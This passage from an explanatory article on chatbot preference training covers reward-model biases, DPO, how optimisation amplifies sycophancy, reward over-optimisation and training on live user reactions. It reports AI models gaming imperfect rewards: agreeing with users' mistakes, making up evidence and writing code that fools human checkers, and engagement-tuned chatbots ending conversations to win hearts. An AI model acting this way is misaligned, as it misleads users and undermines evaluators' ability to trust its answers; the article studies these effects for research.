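Reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. The human data may be one source of this bias, because crowdworkers overlook errors in assertive answers, but the study did not trace its cause. In the same tests, every model sometimes rewarded agreement with a user's wrong suggestion.

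Some habits are harder to see. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model's writing, relative to other models, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A reward model may therefore reward a chatbot for writing in a familiar style. All five reward models also favoured some positions in a list of options over others.

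### Training on the comparisons directly

The reward model can add errors of its own, which is a possible reason to do without one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The method relies on a formula for the chatbot that RLHF would ideally produce. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the chatbot gives answer y before this training, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Let β be the optimisation strength, which sets how far training may move the chatbot from its starting behaviour in pursuit of reward. A larger β here means a stronger push, though many papers use β for the inverse. The ideal result is

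p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, one can rearrange this to express the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities:

r(y) = (1/β) × [ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + ln Z]

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives

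P(A beats B) = σ((1/β) × [ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))])

DPO adjusts the chatbot's probabilities to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under this formula. In the Great Wall example, the best fit again makes the expression inside σ equal to 0.405. With β = 1, this multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the chatbot now gives A 60 times for every 40 times it gives B. A larger β would shift the odds less.

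So DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the same votes and the same assumption about what they mean. If raters leaned towards long answers, raising the probability of the winners raises the probability of long answers. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found the same. The problem of pooled raters remains, because DPO fits the same likelihood to votes from the same mixture of people. DPO also gives developers less warning, because they can test a reward model's habits before any chatbot learns from it, whereas DPO's scores exist only as the probabilities of an already trained chatbot.

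### Testing a reward model before using it

The most direct test is to score pairs of answers that differ in one feature. The original Great Wall answers differ in two, because A is both livelier and false. A developer could write four versions: lively and false, plain and false, lively and true, plain and true. Comparing the scores of the two true versions shows how much liveliness affects the reward model's score, and comparing the two lively versions shows how much truth affects it. Comparing the lively false version with the plain true one shows which feature has more effect when they conflict. One set proves little, so a developer would need hundreds, with human judgements of the same pairs to show whether raters share the habit.

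Public benchmarks now include tests of this kind. RM-Bench has Easy pairs, in which the better answer also has the more attractive style, and Hard pairs, in which the worse answer does. One reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) picked the better answer in 87.6% of Easy pairs and 42.0% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Its average over Easy, Normal and Hard pairs was 67%, which hides the problem. When the researchers corrected the model for length alone, its bias towards long answers became a bias against them. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard pairs but fell to 46.3% on Easy ones.

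*BiasReducer* (2026) describes two other tests. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial qualities, including assertiveness, sycophancy and an air of authority. Arena-StyleConflict takes real users' votes and keeps the pairs in which the user rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. This shows whether a reward model can match users' votes when length and formatting don't sway them. But it treats the user's vote as correct, and a benchmark built that way would mark a reward model correct for scoring answer A above answer B.

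A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't reliably produce a better chatbot. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports results for nine strong reward models of the same lineage as the chatbot they trained. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the chatbots trained on them by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best chatbot came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of different individuals, predicted the ranking of trained chatbots better than two rival benchmarks did, but its rank correlation was only 0.37.

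One reason may be that a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. On one benchmark, the share of correct verdicts correlated at 0.366 with the quality of the chatbots trained afterwards. A score that also required sound reasoning correlated at 0.947. The comparison included the researchers' own models, which they had trained to reason soundly, so the result needs to be repeated on other models.

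A more basic limit is that a benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, while a chatbot in training learns to produce new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts it to another feature or overcorrects. In their proof, the same corrected reward model, with the same benchmark results, leads to different outcomes depending on which chatbot it trains.

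They also produced such a shift in practice by subtracting a length penalty from a current reward model's scores while training a small chatbot with 3 billion parameters. Its answers shrank from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had caused neither change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

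Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a reward model by using it for best-of-N selection or brief reinforcement learning on at least two different chatbots, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been eliminated rather than shifted elsewhere.

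## Optimising against the reward: how a small bias grows

When 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A about the Great Wall to answer B, which corrects the user's error, a reward model that fits their votes scores A 0.405 higher. This difference affects users only once a developer trains a chatbot on that reward. How often the chatbot then gives answer A depends on how strongly the training optimises for the reward and on what the chatbot tended to say beforehand.

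### Reward minus a penalty for moving

For each prompt, RLHF maximises the average reward minus the penalty that holds the chatbot near its starting behaviour:

(average of r(y)) − (1/β) × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the chatbot's probabilities from their starting values p₀(y) to their new values p(y). It is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the answers the trained chatbot gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting values.

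To find the best probabilities, imagine shifting a little probability from one answer to another. At the maximum no such shift can help, so r(y) − (1/β) ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) has to be the same for every answer. Rearranging that condition gives the formula on which DPO also relies:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e to the power β times its reward, and Z again makes the total 1.

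With two answers, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.405β), which is 1.5 to the power β. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, β = 1 reproduces the raters' 60 to 40 split, as it does in DPO. At β = 5 the chatbot gives A 88% of the time, and at β = 10 it gives A 98% of the time, though only 60% of raters preferred A.

When β = 5, giving A 88% of the time produces a higher total than always giving A or keeping an even split. The average reward is 0.358 and the penalty is 0.067, for a total of 0.292. Always giving A would raise the reward to 0.405 but also raise the penalty to 0.139, reducing the total to 0.267. An even split would have no penalty, but its total would be only 0.203.

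Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, applies the same reward without further training. If A always scores higher, best-of-4 returns B only when all four draws are B. If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, that happens 6% of the time, so users get A 94% of the time. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the size of A's lead makes no difference. If the raters had split 51 to 49 in favour of A, training at β = 5 would have raised A's share only to about 55%, but best-of-4 would still have returned A 94% of the time.

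The starting point matters as much as the push:

| A's share at the start | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% | 94% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% | 34% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% | 4% |

### When optimisation makes agreement more common

A real chatbot can write countless answers to one prompt, and a reward model may like some of the agreeing ones and dislike others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, worked out when training on a reward makes agreement with a user's mistake more common overall. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the mistake and 0 if it corrects it. Then the formula for p(y) implies that

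change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers the chatbot would have given before training. It is positive if agreeing answers have a higher exp(βr) on average than correcting ones, and agreement then becomes more common. If q is the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ the average of exp(βr) among them and m₀ its average among the corrections, the same change can be written as

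q(1 − q) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

For the Great Wall at β = 5, q is 0.5, m₁ is 7.59, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.30. A rises by 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either kind of answer, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind. Training should therefore have little effect where the chatbot almost always states a fact correctly, whatever the user believes.

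When the push is weak, the condition is simpler. Agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user's mistake earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. The change is roughly β × q(1 − q) × the reward gap, which is the first average minus the second. With β = 1 in the Great Wall example, this gives 0.25 × 0.405, or about 10 percentage points, which matches the rise from 50% to 60%.

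The effect of strong optimisation is harder to predict, because exp(βr) gives more and more weight to the highest rewards as β grows. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of the effect reverses. In a similar case with invented numbers, half of a chatbot's answers correct the user and get a reward of 1, 45% agree and get 0, and 5% agree so persuasively that they get 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.5, so the reward gap is −0.5, and at β = 0.1 agreement falls slightly, from 50% to 49%. At β = 1 it rises to 85%, because the few persuasive answers now get most of the weight.

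Best-of-N behaves in the same way. Shapira and colleagues show that its effect on agreement is N times the covariance between g and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the chatbot's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, only answers with scores near the top affect the result. In the invented example, best-of-2 cuts agreement from 50% to 30%, but best-of-64 raises it to 96%. A brief trial of a reward model, of the kind Lamparth and colleagues recommend, could therefore suggest that the reward reduces sycophancy when longer training would increase it.

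### Why winning most comparisons is not enough

The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. If those choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between two answers is the log-odds of the vote between them. Shapira and colleagues use this to show that the reward gap equals the average of

ln(P / (1 − P))

over all pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting answer, where P is the chance that raters choose the agreeing one.

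The gap can be negative even when raters usually prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose there is one correction and ten equally likely agreeing answers. Nine of them beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, perhaps because it is rude or absurd, beats it 1% of the time. Each of the nine contributes log-odds of 0.405 and the tenth contributes −4.595, so the gap, which is their mean, is about −0.09. Weak optimisation therefore makes agreement slightly less common, even though agreement wins 54% of all the votes. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any average win rate short of 100%.

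The same arithmetic can make the reward favour agreement even when raters usually choose the correction. Corrections might win nine comparisons 60% of the time and lose the tenth almost every time, perhaps because that correction is so curt that nobody likes it. The reward gap would then favour agreement. So a count of how often raters choose the more agreeable answer, such as the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues made for three datasets, can't by itself establish which way training will push, because a few near-unanimous pairs can outweigh many close ones.

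Raters' choices don't always fit the Bradley-Terry model. In one of the paper's constructed cases, raters mostly prefer c to b, b to d, and d to c, so no set of rewards can match all three votes. The average log-odds there favour agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.066. Average log-odds above about 0.22 still guarantee a positive gap if every vote share, real and predicted, lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average.

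Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they like answers that support the user, or because they share the user's misconception and like answers that match it. Either reason would produce the same 60 votes in the Great Wall example.

### How often real reward models favour agreement

To measure reward gaps, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored the answers. All three were trained on human comparisons, and they ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

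On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply. On most prompts, correcting the user earned a higher average reward, so training would tend to reduce sycophancy. The studies of raters' choices also found no general preference for being agreed with when wrong. But on the 30 to 40% of prompts where agreeing answers scored higher, the reward pushes the chatbot towards the user's mistake.

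The measurement has some weaknesses. The instructions to agree may also have made answers warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional intensity, so part of the gap may be a preference for style. Some prompts contain no misconception. In one whose scores the paper plots, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue. The reward models are also small and open, while developers of leading chatbots often use larger private ones.

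Next, the team tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Llama 3. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts with a positive gap and less common on the others. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and pick the answers, so some agreement was expected. The test does show that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to write carries over to another model's ordinary answers.

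The team also compared the instruction-tuned chatbot with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. That version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This can happen even when most prompts have a negative reward gap, because the overall change depends on the size of the gaps and on how undecided the chatbot was on each prompt. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models and can't separate the effect of the reward gap from everything else that changed in training.

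### The smallest penalty that cancels the effect

Shapira and colleagues then asked how to stop training from increasing agreement with mistakes while changing as little else as possible. Their answer is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

They prove that training with this penalty produces the chatbot closest in KL to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all chatbots that agree no more often than the starting model did. In the Great Wall example, m₁ is exp(0.405β) and m₀ is 1, so λ is 0.405 for any β, and the penalty removes exactly the lead that the votes gave to A.

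In general, the right penalty depends on β. In the invented example with the rare persuasive answers, no penalty is needed at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 the penalty must be about 1.76. The formula also requires a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. The paper therefore describes a variant with a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief, which keeps average agreement at its starting level.

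The penalty only stops agreement from rising. A chatbot that repeated the false claim about the Great Wall half the time would continue to do so, though the user presumably never wanted it. The penalty also requires a detector that can identify when a user is mistaken and when an answer goes along with the mistake, which is difficult when an answer merely avoids the subject. Any detector will make errors, and training against it can teach the chatbot to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty.

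The theory also idealises both stages of RLHF. It assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward that can take any value for each answer, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real systems meet none of these conditions exactly, and Shapira and colleagues accept that this could change the size of the predicted effects.

### Over-optimisation

With limited data, a reward model makes mistakes that no rater made, and optimisation favours the answers it overrates. Over-optimisation means pushing the learned reward so far that it keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops rising or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their experiments would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT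 work in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised chatbots against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of KL, the curves were close to

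- best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each experiment and the starting model scores 0. In the formula for best-of-N the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, so a developer who overshoots by a factor of two has lost everything the optimisation gained. With reinforcement learning the decline is slower, and the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The team had fitted the best-of-N curve to data up to N = 1,000 before they tested it up to N = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

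Gao and colleagues think two kinds of error are involved, the first of which is noise. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error of the same spread, then half of any gain in the proxy score is real and half is luck. This noise wastes effort but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second kind, errors on answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

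With larger proxy models or more comparisons, the gold score peaked higher and started to fall later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything. Increasing the chatbot's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters had little effect on how much it over-optimised. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given KL distance from the starting model, the score was no better than without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

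*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

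Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of n random answers is expected to be about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, so they can't support a gain much above √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations. A separate argument shows that a model whose KL divergence from its starting point is K can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. Equating the two bounds gives a sensible KL limit of around ln M, since a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks over-optimisation.

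In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, even when random noise flipped a third of the labels, but a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Under the rule, increasing the data tenfold, from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only about 11%. The experiments covered best-of-N and a calculation that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a chatbot.

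All of these studies treat the labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because labels can also depart from what people really want. In the Great Wall example the reward model matches the raters perfectly, so the gold curve would not show the problem. As β goes from 1 to 10, the reward and the raters' approval both keep rising, while the share of true answers falls from 40% to 2%. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, more comparisons from the same kind of rater would justify stronger optimisation, which makes answer A more common.

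### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

To test whether this happens with real people, researchers need tasks where they can establish the truth and also ask raters what they think. Wen and colleagues used two such tasks. In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

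The team ran RLHF with three rewards. For reading, they trained one reward model on people's judgements, made without a time limit, of arguments on the same kind of question, and another on about 39,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest of the problem's tests. The team chose this because their raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's (0.63).

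The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The team sampled 250 questions for each task.

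| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increases of 24.1 points for the first reading reward and 18.3 for programming therefore don't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. After the model was trained on the first reading reward, raters did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

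Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Less effort can't explain it either, since raters used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The answers had changed. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. A rater accepted one wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests. One of its programs passed every test a rater tried but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

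When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on true correctness, correctness improved and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the earlier results. The comparison is fairly clean for programming but less so for reading, where the correctness reward depended only on which answer the model chose. The model was therefore not rewarded for improving its arguments, which raters often found unconvincing.

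The programming result is the weakest evidence about preference training. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests, and no preference signal was involved, though the reward did imitate how the raters worked. The reading results are closer to ordinary RLHF, especially the one with Chatbot Arena votes. However, the paper's summary of the training data lists only the question and the answer options as the model's input, not the passage. If the model trained without the passage, it had little chance of becoming more accurate and could improve only its arguments. Other parts of the paper suggest that it did have the passage, since they describe answers that pick misleading fragments from it, and training on true correctness did raise accuracy. A replication should establish whether the model had the passage before anyone relies on the reading results.

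Three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length, and raters with an hour might have caught most of the errors. But the people whose judgements trained the first reading reward had no time limit, and the model trained on that reward still misled the time-limited raters. Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill or time, and they tested only these two tasks. A more capable model might gain more real accuracy from the same training, or it might become more persuasive when wrong. We can't tell which from an experiment with two 7-billion-parameter models.

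The experiment does not suggest that the models intended to mislead anyone. An existing method for detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues found that it did little better than chance on their models, possibly because no one had set out to train them to mislead.

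### Whether agreement comes from internet text instead

The internet contains many examples of people agreeing with each other's mistakes, so a base model could learn to agree before raters have judged any of its answers. On this view, the tendency attributed to preference training was already present in the base model.

The formula for p(y) supports part of the objection. It multiplies starting probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues likewise write that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one. They trace the bias to the learned reward, but the starting model also has to produce some agreeing answers for optimisation to amplify.

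Even without preference training, base models sometimes go along with a false assumption, as GPT-3 did when it accepted the premise about eating socks. But the base models that Yao and colleagues tested rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, which suggests that internet text alone doesn't explain this kind of sycophancy. This doesn't show that preference training is the cause, because the example answers in instruction tuning may also teach a model to defer. Base models are also hard to test, since the result may depend on whether the prompt looks like a forum thread, an exam or an interview.

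Training that only amplifies an existing tendency can still add most of the false answers. In the table for the Great Wall, a chatbot that starts out giving answer A 1% of the time gives it 7% of the time after training at β = 5. One of those seven false answers in every hundred would have been there anyway. The other six would disappear if either the starting tendency or the reward were removed. Responsibility for them can't be divided between the two, just as the area of a field can't be divided between its length and its width. A developer can usefully ask how much sycophancy would fall if they changed the reward and left the starting model alone.

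The distinction between amplifying and creating is also less clear in practice than in the formula, because the formula treats each prompt separately, while training adjusts parameters that all prompts share. The general lesson about agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of could therefore spread to prompts where the chatbot had almost never agreed with a mistake and where the raters would have preferred a correction.

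A direct test would train two copies of one instruction-tuned model, one on an ordinary learned reward and the other on the same reward with the gap removed. If sycophancy rose equally in both, the reward gap would not be the cause. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning in existing before-and-after comparisons, including Sharma and colleagues' work on Claude 2 and the Llama 3 pair that Shapira and colleagues examined. However, these comparisons lack a training run with the gap removed.

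## Training on live users' reactions

Raters cost money and have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Once a chatbot is public, the people who write the prompts react to its answers, and a developer can record those reactions and train on them.

### Why developers turn to their users

Users' reactions cost a developer almost nothing to collect, so it can keep retraining without paying for new labels. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give two more reasons to train on reactions: users who like a product use it more, which benefits the company, and their reactions can help a chatbot adapt to each of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that raters who follow a developer's guidelines can't represent the varied goals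 and values of a very large public.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its programming model, Composer. Developers mostly train such models in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. So the company also trains Composer on how real users respond to its work, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

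### What each signal measures

| Signal | Who supplies it | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The few who bother to click | The answer seemed helpful or accurate, or did not | It agreed with the user, or rightly refused a request |
| Heart or other emoji | A few users, often in personal conversations | Warmth or gratitude | A pleasant goodbye |
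| Retry (asking for another answer) | Users who want something different | The answer fell short | Curiosity about the alternatives |
| Copied text or kept edits | People putting the answer to use | The answer was good enough to use | An error they haven't noticed yet |
| Conversation length | Everyone | Interest | A problem that remains unsolved |
| Return visits | Everyone who has tried the product | Lasting value | Habit or loneliness |

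The most explicit signals come from the fewest people. Han and colleagues report that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chai, an app where people chat with characters, asked for a star rating on 5% of answers. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum, so they give little information about what separates a good answer from an adequate one.

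Conversation length and return visits can be measured for every user, but they are hard to trace to any one answer. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions were easy to predict from a model's answers, but warn that more distant signals, such as return visits, can be much harder to predict.

The researchers also checked whether people who react favourably come back. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. Ten points is a large difference, equal to one more reaction in every ten messages. The analysis allowed for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but it can't show that better answers brought them back, because someone who enjoys talking to chatbots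 may both send more hearts and return more often.

### Learning from a single thumb

The Bradley-Terry model and DPO need two answers to the same prompt, but a user normally sees only one. A developer can instead train a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced another method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on answers labelled good or bad. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

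Let r be ln(p(y)/p₀(y)), which measures how much more likely training has made an answer, and let z be the reference point. KTO gives each labelled answer a value:

- good answer: σ(b(r − z))
- bad answer: σ(b(z − r))

Training adjusts the chatbot to maximize the average value, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. The reference point z is the KL distance from the starting model, or in practice an estimate of it that takes little compute. The developer chooses the constant b, which the paper calls β. A larger b makes the value level off sooner as r moves away from z, so b plays much the same role as 1/β in the DPO formula.

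Suppose a user gives an answer a thumbs-up and b is 1. At the start, r and z are both 0 and the value is 0.5. If training doubles the answer's probability, r rises to 0.69, and if the chatbot has otherwise changed little, so that z is only 0.1, the value rises to 0.64. But if training doubled the probability by changing the chatbot's answers to everything, z might also rise to 0.69, and the value would still be 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what specifically made the answer good.

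Users rarely give equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so KTO lets developers weight them differently. When there are ten bad answers for every good one, the paper recommends counting each good one 10 to 15 times as heavily. In one test, the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers, and KTO still produced a better model than DPO did with the full data. In another, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The resulting model beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, but the difference was within the margin of error.

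Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels by splitting up existing comparisons, so these tests don't show how well KTO works with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. The method gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict what the model already does. This reduces the effect of mistaken clicks, but it may also discard rare cases that matter. Like the methods that use pairs, KTO can't distinguish a thumbs-up for accuracy from one for agreement. A user who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will probably label answer A, which repeats the claim, as good without ever seeing answer B.

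### Trials on real users

Irvine and colleagues ran an early public trial of this approach at Chai. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model tuned on novels and other literature. For each message, a small reward model scored four candidate replies and the app sent the highest-scoring one. The team did not retrain the chatbot itself. They built three such reward models and compared each with the plain chatbot in a 30-day A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their reactions.

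| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most but increased retention the least. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide even to retention, the company's own goal, and the trial did not measure whether users benefited. The paper appears to be an unfinished draft, with placeholders for some numbers, and its chatbot is very old by current standards. But the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance.

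Han and colleagues later used hearts to train the chatbot itself. They first trained a reward model to predict the chance that a message would receive a heart, using a million messages from Meta's assistant, a tenth of which had received one. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave. The team then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts at once, varying only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

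| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28% increase is from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval is 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the team assigned users rather than prompts to versions, and one user may send many prompts. The result for the aggressive version is much more certain.

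The trained versions' replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, fell by 16%, and the safety score also fell. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in helpfulness.

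The goodbyes are a clear case of over-optimisation. People often send a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A reward for conversation length would presumably have done the opposite, which suggests that neither signal measures whether the user was finished.

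Han and colleagues also noticed that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores. They relied on the other two rewards to make up for this.

### Developers' accounts from later products

A later Meta project gave live signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built with the stated aim of increasing engagement. The researchers trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes, send a heart, click a thumb or write feedback. The signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, so paid annotators' choices remained the main reward. Of these predictions, the researchers used only those for replies and thumbs-up, to select training examples. They call the use of such signals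 in reinforcement learning an open question.

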